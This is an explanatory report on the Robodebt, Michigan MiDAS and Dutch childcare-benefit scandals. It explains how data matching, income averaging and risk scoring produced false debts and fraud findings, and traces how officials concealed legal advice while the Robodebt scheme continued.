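# Automated benefit decisions that wrongly accused citizens: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's MiDAS

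## How agencies detect overpaid benefits, and where automation comes in

Between about 2005 and 2019, agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used automated or partly automated systems to pursue people for supposedly overpaid benefits. Tens or hundreds of thousands of these accusations were wrong. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, raised debts against people who had received income support. Michigan's computer system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), produced fraud findings against unemployed workers. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused roughly 26,000 parents of cheating on childcare benefit and demanded the whole allowance back, in many cases tens of thousands of euros. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

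### Why payments go wrong

Many benefits are means-tested, so the payment shrinks as the recipient's income rises. To pay the right amount, an agency has to know what a person earned and in which period. Australian law bases each income support payment on what the recipient actually earned in that fortnight, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains. Unemployment insurance in Michigan is not strictly means-tested, since workers qualify through past employment, but claimants report weekly and their earnings in a week affect what they can draw. Dutch childcare benefit covers between a third and 96 per cent of the hourly cost of care, up to a maximum rate, depending on the parents' combined income and the number of children. For years the Dutch tax administration paid benefits first and checked entitlement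 afterwards.

All of these arrangements produce wrong payments even when recipients are honest. A shop assistant who reports ten hours of work for the fortnight and then picks up an extra shift on the last day is overpaid, and if her employer cancels a shift she has already reported, she is underpaid. A Dutch parent who gets a pay rise in September may turn out to have been overpaid since January. Agencies also make mistakes, such as entering a figure twice or failing to act on a change that the recipient reported.

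Irregular earnings are normal among benefit recipients. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that Australian benefit rules had long encouraged recipients to take part-time and casual work. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on officials involved in Robodebt, found that many recipients' earnings varied significantly from fortnight to fortnight.

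An overpayment is benefit money that went to someone who was not entitled to it, whether through fraud, an honest mistake or the agency's own error. A fraud finding is much more serious because it is an official decision that a person deliberately gave false information to get benefits, and it usually adds a penalty to the debt. For a fraud finding, Michigan law requires both an overpayment and an intentional, material misrepresentation or omission that caused it, according to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, an opinion in a lawsuit that accused claimants brought over MiDAS. Pay records can help establish that money was paid in error, but they contain no information about intent, so someone who lied and someone who misread a form can have identical records.

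Robodebt raised debts without formally finding anyone guilty of fraud, but it also added a ten per cent "recovery fee" to many of them. The royal commission that investigated the scheme in 2022 and 2023 observed that such a penalty presupposed that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income, and that nobody seemed to have considered what evidence this would take. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the passage.

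### Data matching and the burden of proof

Agencies cannot observe people's earnings directly, so they look for errors by data matching, which compares their own records with another body's, such as tax data, to find people whose figures disagree. Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits programme Centrelink, had since 2004 compared the earnings its recipients declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, described the procedure in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). Each year the department compiled a file of everyone who had received income support, with names, dates of birth and past addresses but without tax file numbers, whose use the law restricts. The comparison found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff had time to investigate only the 20,000 or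 so that a risk matrix ranked highest, and about one in five of those investigations ended with no debt.

A discrepancy justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove an overpayment. The two sets of records may cover different periods (a year in one, a fortnight in the other) or list the same employer under different names, or they may include income that the benefit rules exclude. The periods differed in Michigan, where MiDAS compared quarterly income with weekly benefits. Someone has to find out what the person earned in the relevant period, and the outcome often depends on who does this.

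The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence that settles a dispute. Under the older Australian procedure, the department carried most of it. A compliance officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if these did not arrive or did not resolve the discrepancy, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. From July 2015, staff stopped getting records from employers. The department instead wrote to recipients about the discrepancy and relied on the tax data if they did not explain it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department used the letter to invite recipients to rebut an inference that they had under-reported their income.

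Rebutting it could be hard. Glenn describes the case of Ms C, who studied and worked casually for several employers in 2013. In late 2016 she was told she owed A$4,386.09. The department asked for payslips from three years earlier, but one employer no longer operated and another had archived its records. She eventually supplied payslips and other evidence, and in January 2017 a manual reassessment reduced the debt to A$507.55, about a ninth of the original amount. By then a debt collection agency had already demanded the full A$4,386.09.

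Michigan put the burden on claimants more harshly. The software sent a questionnaire to people it had flagged, and failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later appeal ruling. The system thus treated an unanswered form as proof of intent, although people also leave forms unanswered because they have moved or never saw them. In the Netherlands, a family could lose its entire childcare benefit over a missing signature.

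### Three jobs for a computer

Australian staff left about 280,000 discrepancies alone each year because investigating them by hand cost too much. These discrepancies looked like uncollected money, which helps explain the appeal of automation. A computer can take over three different parts of the work. It can calculate a debt from income and entitlement, choose whom to check, or issue the decision. In the last case, called an automatic determination, a letter with legal force goes out without a member of staff examining the case.

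Robodebt calculated debts and issued payment demands for people already identified by data matching. MiDAS flagged claimants, calculated what they owed and, in many cases, issued the fraud finding. The Dutch system mainly selected applications for staff to check. It used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, and picked those rated most likely to be wrong.

Of the three systems, MiDAS took automation furthest. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, an automated flag led to an automated questionnaire, then to a determination by "logic trees" (fixed if-then rules), and finally to collection, which included seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages. Staff could step in at most stages and sometimes did. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*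 (2017) distinguishes more than 20,000 cases that the computer decided by itself from roughly 28,000 that it identified but that staff handled to some degree.

Very little of this automation was sophisticated. Robodebt relied mainly on income averaging, which divides a long period's income evenly across shorter ones. According to *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, MiDAS did much the same with quarterly income and otherwise followed rules that people had written. Of the three, only the Dutch model involved statistical prediction.

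The harm depends on which job goes wrong. A faulty formula produces a wrong debt for everyone whose circumstances it mishandles, every time it runs. Faulty selection sends honest people to be checked, which is unpleasant, and unjust if it keeps happening to the same kinds of people, but a fair check can still clear them. A faulty automatic determination is made without that check, so the person's remaining protection is an appeal.

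### Why most flags can be false

When fraud is rare, a test that selects claimants for investigation can flag more honest people than fraudsters, and better programming only partly removes this problem. Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2 per cent of them, or 2,000, commit fraud. A test that flags 95 per cent of the fraudsters and 10 per cent of everyone else would catch 1,900 fraudsters, but it would also flag 9,800 of the 98,000 honest claimants.

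| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Committed fraud | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 88,300 | 100,000 |

Of the 11,700 people with a flag, 9,800 are innocent, so about 84 per cent of the flags are wrong. The reason is that honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, and a small fraction of a very large group can easily exceed nearly all of a small one. Statisticians call the 2 per cent the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of fraudsters that the test flags and *f* the share of honest people that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

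*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

which here is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.098), or about 16 per cent.

Catching more fraudsters hardly reduces the share of flags that are wrong. Even if the test found all 2,000 of them, 83 per cent of its flags would be wrong. Flagging fewer honest people helps much more. If the test flagged 2 per cent of them instead of 10, about half its flags would be right. The base rate matters just as much. With the original test, 30 per cent of flags would be wrong if 20 per cent of claimants cheated, and 98 per cent would be wrong if 0.2 per cent did.

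These percentages are invented, but real fraud rates may well be towards the low end. The evidence before the Robodebt royal commission was that welfare fraud in Australia was minuscule, according to a summary of its report by the country's foreign affairs department. Overpayments are much more common than fraud, but the same reasoning applies to them once an agency works down a ranked list. In an extract reprinted by Self Employed Australia, the commission thought that the 20,000 or so files staff had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of that year's overpayments. If so, a larger share of the people with the remaining discrepancies owed nothing.

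Screening is still useful if staff then look at each case, because the flagged group in the example contains fraudsters at eight times the rate of the whole population. If staff obtain payslips, and these clear 19 in 20 of the innocent people and none of the guilty, 490 innocent people and 1,900 fraudsters remain. About a fifth of the remaining accusations are then false. That is still too many, but far fewer than the 84 per cent that would be false if the agency treated every flag as a finding of fraud.

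Income averaging can produce a false debt even when the data match has joined the right records and every figure in them is correct, so the base rate does not explain everything that went wrong.

### The three cases in outline

The published totals count different things. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates that Robodebt affected about 450,000 people, while the government's refunds went to some 381,000. In Michigan, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* puts the number of people wrongly accused at approximately 40,000. A wider state review reversed about 44,000 fraud cases, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent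 of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The Dutch figure counts parents but not their children. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for the latest Robodebt compensation.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2015–2019 | 2013–2015 | About 2005–2019 |
| Agency | Department of Human Services (Centrelink), Australia | Unemployment Insurance Agency, Michigan | Tax and Customs Administration, Netherlands |
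| What the agency automated | Calculating debts and issuing notices, after a data match | Flagging claimants, calculating debts, issuing many fraud findings and starting collection | Choosing which applications staff checked, for part of the period |
| Approximate number accused | 450,000 people affected (SBS's figure) | 40,000 people wrongly accused (Carr's figure) | 26,000 parents wrongly accused |
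| How it ended | The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019 and later refunded them; a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026 | The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015; a court approved a US$20 million settlement in January 2024 | The cabinet resigned in January 2021; the state set up compensation for the parents |

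## Robodebt: how averaged income became a debt

Robodebt's calculation began with the total that a person's employers had reported paying them over a year, which could be accurate. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, which the tax data did not show, so the department divided the total to get a fortnightly average.

### From a tax record to a debt

The National Anti-Corruption Commission sets out the method as officials first proposed it, and Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes it in operation. Murphy was the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement of a class action by recipients. The method had five steps:

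1. The department took the income that employers had reported to the tax office for a financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June.
2. It divided this income evenly over the fortnights of the year, or over the period for which the employer had recorded the person as employed.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the comparison pointed to an overpayment, it wrote to the person, asking them to confirm or update their income by a set date.
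5. If the person sent nothing, or not enough to explain the difference, it treated the average as their real income, recalculated the benefit and demanded the difference back.

When a recipient did not reply, the average replaced the payroll records that staff had once requested from employers. The department had averaged incomes before, but never in the way this proposal required, according to the royal commission's report, as quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), which approved a later settlement.

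Even people who replied could end up with an averaged debt. Glenn found that many of those who complained to the Ombudsman had not realised that the system would average their income unless they entered an amount for every fortnight. Someone who accepted a correct annual total online had therefore agreed to the averaging without knowing it. The first letters also left out the phone number of the team that handled these reviews, so people rang Centrelink's general lines and waited.

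In a 2019 follow-up to Glenn's report, Commonwealth Ombudsman Michael Manthorpe examined the letters again. Until September 2018, the department warned recipients only that it might apply the tax office's dates and income to their record. It did not explain that it would average the income or that this could change the debt. A linked web page described the averaging but not its consequences.

### A worked example

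Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Her job ends, and she spends the other 13 fortnights of the financial year on Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment payment. She earns nothing during those fortnights and correctly reports no income. She is entitled to the full payment, which was about A$530 a fortnight for a single person without children at the start of 2017.

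Divided by 26, her income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. Under the Newstart income test for 2016–17, the first A$104 of fortnightly income made no difference to the payment. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents. An income of A$1,000 therefore reduced the payment by

0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = 75 + 447.60 = A$522.60

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
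|---|---:|---:|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | Not on benefit | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | Not on benefit | A$522.60 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment is A$6,793.80, nearly everything she received. With the ten per cent recovery fee, the demand rises to A$7,473.18. She owes nothing. (The sum leaves out small supplements and the Working Credit, a concession that lets people keep more of their benefit when they take up work.)

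The false debt arises because the department averaged the income over a longer period than the person worked. If it had used a record showing that the job ended in December, it would have divided the A$26,000 by 13 fortnights, assigned no income to the months on benefit and found no debt. The same error affected Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to concede that her debt was invalid. She had worked full time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a payment for students. She told the royal commission it was "really obvious" that the department had averaged her pay over the whole year.

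Correct dates would not have helped a casual worker who stayed with one employer all year but had many shifts in some months and none in others.

Averaging could also understate a real debt. Suppose a man earns A$300 in each of 13 fortnights on Newstart, reports none of it, and has no income or benefit for the rest of the year. His true overpayment is A$102.60 a fortnight, or A$1,333.80 in all. Averaging over the year halves his fortnightly income to A$150 and produces a debt of only A$299. Glenn noted that averaging favoured some recipients and overstated the debts of others.

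Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. He was using "accurate" in a narrow sense. In the woman's case, the arithmetic is correct, but the debt is false because one input is an assumption about when she earned her money.

### What each phase automated

The department changed the scheme's name and procedures several times. Services Australia, the agency that succeeded the department, lists a pilot in early 2015 and four later versions in its staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Glenn and Manthorpe supply most of the detail.

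| Period | Name | How the work was divided |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 to mid-2016 | PAYG Manual Intervention Process | Staff applied the new method by hand |
| July 2016 to early 2017 | Online Compliance Intervention | The system sent letters, calculated debts, issued notices and often added the recovery fee |
| 2017 to September 2018 | Employment Income Confirmation | The system still averaged, but staff did more to contact people before raising a debt |
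| October 2018 to November 2019 | Check and Update Past Income | New reviews used a redesigned website, with averaging still behind it |

(PAYG stands for "pay as you go", the system under which Australian employers deduct income tax from wages.)

For a year from July 2015, officers averaged income by hand to work through 100,000 discrepancies, while the department was building the same method into its online system.

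In July 2016 the department released 1,000 cases into the online system, and in September it began the full rollout. It had stored its matched data since 2010–11, so it could now review every discrepancy from that year onwards. It expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission called the automation "extremely rigid" and described it as a set of business rules that could take only predefined actions on the data it received.

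After widespread public criticism, the department paused the system in January 2017 to make changes. It put the helpline number on the first page of the letter and stopped charging the recovery fee to people who made contact before it raised a debt. Before raising a debt against someone who had not replied, it now looked for confirmation that the letter had arrived, and an officer had to try phoning the person at least twice. New guidance allowed staff to use their legal powers to obtain income records for some recipients who could not get them themselves.

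These changes cut the share of debts to which the department added the recovery fee from about 71 per cent between July 2016 and January 2017 to about 37 per cent between February 2017 and October 2018. But the department still averaged the income of people who did not reply or could not document their earnings. It stopped raising debts this way only on 19 November 2019, when it told staff that they, not the computer, would now work out the debts, according to The New Daily (2019).

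### How many recipients had steady earnings

Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. In his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, examined how common such people were.

The Department of Social Services, which is responsible for benefit policy, gave the commission data on people who received Newstart, Youth Allowance, Austudy or either of two kinds of Parenting Payment between 2010–11 and 2018–19. Recipients of these five payments made up about 91 per cent of the people Robodebt reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

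Whiteford summarises the results in an article republished by Austaxpolicy, a tax policy website. Among recipients who had income, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was around 5 per cent for Newstart and Austudy and between 5 and 10 per cent for Parenting Payment.

More than 90 per cent of the people with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed by more than A$200. In part of the Newstart income test, the benefit fell by 50 or 60 cents for each extra dollar of income, so a A$200 error in a fortnight's income within that range would change the payment by A$100 to A$120.

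Many people also claimed for only part of a year. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015–16, and during the year some 500,000 joined and 325,000 left. A person who moves between a job and Newstart is in much the same position as the woman in the example, even if their wage was steady while they worked.

Whiteford's percentages describe recipients with income in general, and some people with uneven earnings had also failed to report their earnings, so the percentages are not an error rate for Robodebt. The people Robodebt pursued were probably even less likely to have steady earnings, because someone who earned the same amount every fortnight and reported it correctly would rarely have shown up as a discrepancy.

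None of this was obscure. By Whiteford's count, Parliament had changed the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage such irregular work. He had written about the averaging problem in 2017, but he told ANU Reporter, his university's magazine, that he thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

### Why the method broke the law

Murphy explains that the Social Security Act has applied its income tests to fortnightly income since July 2010. The Act treats a payment as a debt if the person was not entitled to it. So to establish a debt from unreported earnings, an official needs evidence that the person earned more in a particular fortnight than they reported.

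An annual total does not show how much someone earned in each fortnight. A$26,000 could be 26 fortnights at A$1,000, 13 fortnights at A$2,000, or a few weeks of highly paid contract work. A missing reply doesn't show when someone worked either. In Amato's case, the government agreed to a court declaration that the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied them that she owed the debt.

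Murphy's 2021 declarations cover only decisions in which the department relied solely on tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount. Averaging might have been defensible if the department had also held, say, an employment contract with a fixed fortnightly salary.

A debt based only on averaged income had no legal basis, even if it happened to be close to what the person had actually been overpaid. In the class action, the government admitted that averaging alone could not establish a debt, but argued that it could keep money it had collected from people who had in fact received too much.

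Parliament could have chosen an annual income test. Terry Dwyer, a former adviser in the prime minister's department, explained the fortnightly test in a comment below Whiteford's article, writing that people might starve if they had to wait a year to learn what they were entitled to. Another reader pointed out that Family Tax Benefit, a payment to parents, depends on annual income, which families estimate in advance and the government checks afterwards. Income support had no such rule, a problem government lawyers had raised in 2014, before Robodebt began.

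### Counting the people and the debts

When the department abandoned averaging in November 2019, the minister responsible, Stuart Robert, said the practice had affected only a "small cohort". The government later accepted in court that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them.

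The class action was larger, with about 648,000 members, because it also included people whose debts the department had calculated from their payslips or bank statements after a Robodebt letter. The following breakdown is based on Murphy's judgment.

| People (approximate) | How the department calculated the debt | What they had paid |
|---:|---|---|
| 381,000 | Wholly or partly by averaging | Some or all of it |
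| 52,000 | Wholly or partly by averaging | Nothing |
| 13,000 | By averaging at first, then from the person's own records | More than the recalculated debt |
| 202,000 | From the person's own records, in some cases after averaging | In the cases that began with averaging, no more than the recalculated debt |

The first two rows make up the 433,000. Adding the third gives 446,000, close to the estimate of 450,000 that SBS reported.

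Other totals count reviews or debts. Between July 2016 and August 2019 the department began 1,159,662 reviews and raised 617,018 debts, according to IT Security Guru's *615,000+ robo-debts raised since data-matching project's inception* (2020). One review could produce several debts if the person had received more than one kind of payment, so at most 53 per cent of reviews had ended in a debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program* refers to 470,000 debts that the government promised in May 2020 to refund or reduce to zero. There were more debts than the 433,000 people affected because some people had more than one averaged debt.

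Muswellbrook Chronicle's *No clarity on how many owed back robo debt* reports that the department's income reviews had found more than 734,000 people were overpaid, but an official told a Senate committee that averaging accounted for only "a proportion" of them.

None of these figures is a count of false debts, and because the class action ended in settlements, no court had to work out how many of the 433,000 people had received too much. The department recorded how often it reduced or cancelled a debt after the person got in touch. Manthorpe gives an average of about 16 per cent before April 2017 and 8 per cent afterwards, similar to the department's other debt programmes. These rates almost certainly understate the errors because they depend on people making contact and finding the evidence, and someone who paid a false debt without arguing would have counted as a success.

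Few people challenged their debts. After Glenn's report, the department wrote to 114,653 people with debts, offering to review the debts and check whether it could remove the recovery fee. Only 4,857 got in touch, and 707 requested a review. The letters went by ordinary post or email, so some may never have arrived. Manthorpe thought the letters should have explained why the department had charged the fee.

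### What it was like to receive a debt

Murphy found that Ms C's trouble finding old payslips was common. In 2016 Parliament also made old debts easier to pursue by repealing a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover social security debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring the limit because it saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

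If people did not pay, the department could take money from their future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. It also passed debts to private collection agencies. The 381,000 people who paid lost an average of about A$1,970, nearly four fortnights of full Newstart for a single person. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Katherine Prygodicz, who gave her name to the class action, was twice pursued for more than A$14,000. The royal commission recommended that the agency should not start or continue recovery while a person was disputing the debt, unless the law expressly allowed it.

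According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commission heard 115 witnesses and received 1,099 submissions. Recipients described both the loss of money and the shame of being treated as cheats. Royal commissioner Catherine Holmes, quoted in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, wrote that Robodebt made many people feel like criminals and that "people were traumatised on the off chance they might owe money". Group members who objected to the 2021 settlement told Murphy of similar hardship and anxiety, and some said they had contemplated suicide.

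Community Legal Centres Australia reports that the commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Another mother told Murphy that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money she said he did not owe. Beach refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt. The settlement he approved in 2026 lets people who were close to someone who died claim compensation if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

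A much larger number, 2,030 deaths, has circulated as the scheme's toll. RMIT's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* traces it to the department's 2018 answer to a senator's question. It counts people who died from any cause between July 2016 and October 2018 after the department sent them a letter about a difference in their income. The letter came before any debt notice, so some of them may never have had a debt. The department had no data on how they died, and in such a large group many people would have died over those two years without Robodebt.

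## Robodebt: the warnings and why the scheme continued

Government lawyers questioned the legality of averaging in 2014, months before staff began using it on Robodebt cases and about five years before the government stopped. Most of the people who could have acted on the warning worked in the Department of Human Services, which devised and operated the scheme, or the Department of Social Services, which employed the specialists in benefit law.

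### The 2014 legal advice

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to carry out more reviews. In a June 2014 memo, the branch wrote that the law was no barrier because a section of the Social Security Act already allowed averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the branch had misread the section, which permits averaging only in the circumstances it lists. Two of the officials behind the proposal, Jason Ryman and Scott Britton, neither of them a lawyer, told the royal commission that averaging had "always been used". In fact, staff had seldom used it, and usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that their income was steady.

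Human Services discussed the idea with Social Services in October 2014, at informal meetings where nobody took minutes. Social Services disliked it and consulted its own lawyers, who advised that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, a policy manager at Social Services, strongly advised his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against the proposal. She later agreed that the legal advice he had described to her was "unequivocal".

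In 2014 Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts staff worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent of the averaged amounts were different. Some of the differences may have been small, but the department had its own reason to doubt the method before it put the proposal to a minister.

### The budget submission of March 2015

On 12 February 2015 Human Services sent the proposal to Scott Morrison, who had become Minister for Social Services in December and was later prime minister. The brief mentioned a need for legislation, but a reader could easily have missed that averaging was the reason, because Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal, had removed words such as "smoothing" and "averaging" from an earlier draft. Morrison signed the brief on 20 February, which allowed the two departments to develop the idea further.

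Six days later Wilson gave Malisa Golightly, her counterpart at Human Services, what she called her bottom line, that the government could not change how it calculated income without legislation. The next day Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would involve no averaging, and he had the text altered to match. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the alterations were cosmetic and that Withnell knew it.

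The Robodebt proposal promised about 867,000 reviews over three years, or 289,000 a year. Staff could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, and nobody planned to hire the additional staff needed. The expected savings of A$1.2 billion depended on automatically averaging the income of people who did not reply.

The Expenditure Review Committee, a group of ministers that decides on budget spending proposals, approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The submission did not mention averaging, and officials had added an assurance that the way they assessed income and calculated overpayments would not change. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. The ministers met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, working from Department of Finance summaries and giving little attention to the attached documents. They deferred to officials and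 relied on a checklist indicating that no legislation was needed. Officials had concealed the use of averaging, which would have prompted a legal question.

It is less clear how long Social Services remained deceived. By the anti-corruption commission's account, the two officials Withnell had misled realised before the committee met that the scheme still involved averaging, but by then they had accepted an argument from Human Services based on existing practice. Compliance officers had long averaged income "as a last resort", after searching for other evidence and finding too little. Ryman and Britton honestly believed that averaging the income of someone who had not replied was the same thing, but under the new scheme nobody searched for other evidence first. The royal commission accepted that Wilson did not know in March 2015 that averaging would go ahead, but thought she had avoided asking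 because the minister wanted the proposal.

The submission provided for a pilot, which could have exposed the problem. In May and June 2015 Human Services tried the process by hand on 2,600 people, and about 60 per cent did not respond, far more than it had assumed. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but Golightly decided not to send it. The royal commission thought that either Campbell preferred to hear the results orally or her subordinates were afraid to give her bad news.

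### Public criticism and the search for a legal basis

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor, a help desk and then more senior managers that the new process could not find all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. Her complaints changed nothing. By December 2016, three months after the full online rollout, recipients and their advocates were making similar complaints in public.

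Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, was responsible for many of the changes made in early 2017, but he did not change income averaging or the burden of proof, partly because he believed that Cabinet's decision bound him. He also responded to criticism by using information about individual recipients in the media, which the royal commission called an abuse of power. Christian Porter, then Minister for Social Services, knew that the scheme averaged incomes, and the royal commission thought he should at least have asked to see the legal advice on it.

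On 25 January 2017 Campbell assured her staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor wrote to her the same day about the scheme's problems. The royal commission found that Campbell did not engage with these problems.

By then a more senior official, Barry Jackson, had requested legal advice on averaging. He did so on 6 January, while standing in for Campbell. Human Services had been raising averaged debts under the scheme for 18 months without obtaining any internal or external advice on whether this was lawful. Its lawyers could produce only weak arguments that it was. The royal commission found that Campbell had officials stop work on the reply because it might expose the scheme's illegality to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had just begun an investigation. It also found that the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, did not recommend an outside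 opinion because she knew her superiors did not want one. The anti-corruption commission later cleared both women of corrupt conduct.

### How the Ombudsman came to endorse the scheme

The Ombudsman's staff met officials from both departments on 16 January 2017. Social Services knew that the Ombudsman's staff were examining whether the scheme was lawful, but Wilson and her colleagues did not mention the 2014 advice. The department then asked Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers who had written that advice, for a second opinion, this time on using averaging as a last resort. She advised that averaged tax data could justify raising a debt. The royal commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced her.

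On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging. Social Services staff drafted a reply enclosing both opinions, but the royal commission found that Wilson decided to leave out the first. Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the brief that Morrison signed in 2015, which referred to legislation, and on 24 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services to explain it. On 1 March the department sent both opinions. It withheld the instructions behind the first one, which would have shown that the lawyers had been considering essentially the same scheme. It also claimed in an accompanying explanation that Human Services had adjusted its process to meet the concerns of 2015, but Human Services had not done so.

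Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, had the 2014 advice five weeks before he published his report, along with a false reason to disregard it. He had two conflicting opinions from one department, which was a good reason to seek a third from outside. Instead, he gave substantial weight to a letter from Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, assuring him that the scheme was operating within the law. Pratt's staff had drafted the letter, and he signed it without making any inquiries or knowing of the 2014 advice.

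Both departments then cited Glenn's report in the scheme's defence. Michael Keenan became Minister for Human Services in December 2017, and his officials told him that the scheme's legal basis was "sound" and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's ability to determine debts accurately. Keenan relied on the Ombudsman, whose seemingly independent endorsement was based on an assurance from inside the government. Pratt had given that assurance relying on his staff.

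Human Services hired the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers to help fix the scheme. The firm finished a report but never delivered it, and in June 2017 the department still paid its final invoice of A$469,622.45. The royal commission concluded that Campbell had stopped the report because its account of the scheme's defects was damaging. The anti-corruption commission found that neither the department nor the firm had any written record of why the report was not delivered.

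### Why losing at the tribunal changed nothing

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside the department's decision. It did so in several averaging cases in 2016 and 2017. On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn's report, the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt.

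Human Services did not appeal. The ruling settled one person's debt, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes. It could do this because tribunal rulings, unlike those of a higher court, do not bind decision-makers in later cases. The tribunal also did not normally publish its first-level rulings on benefits, so other recipients with the same problem, and their lawyers, were unlikely to hear of the case.

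An appeal would have taken the dispute to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions, and perhaps then to the Federal Court, whose judgment would have bound the department. The recipients had won, so only the department had a reason to appeal. By accepting each loss, it kept the legal question out of public view. The evidence does not establish that officials planned this.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She also accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct. By 18 May 2017 she had sent Musolino a summary of the tribunal cases, with a note that the department had no grounds to appeal this ruling. Musolino acknowledged to the royal commission that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring legal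 issues in tribunal rulings.

In July 2017 Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, criticised the scheme's legal basis in a conference paper. A Human Services lawyer emailed Musolino a summary while Hanks was still speaking. Musolino sent Campbell an account that evening, but neither sought outside advice.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, also ruled against debts calculated by averaging. Renée Leon, who had succeeded Campbell as secretary of Human Services, heard about one of his decisions in February 2018 and asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that they had not, because the department had used the information it had at the time. This did not answer the objection that the information could not prove a debt.

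The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level benefit rulings that contain significant conclusions of law, and that both departments tell senior officials about important rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that the aim was to prevent officials from ignoring relevant decisions again.

### The unfinished advice of 2018

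Carney published an article on the scheme in April 2018. Leon asked Musolino more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino told her that officials could rely on the best evidence available. The royal commission said this phrase had no particular legal status, because even the best available evidence may be too weak to support a decision. It considered that Leon, who was new to the post, could reasonably rely on her chief counsel's view of tribunal rulings.

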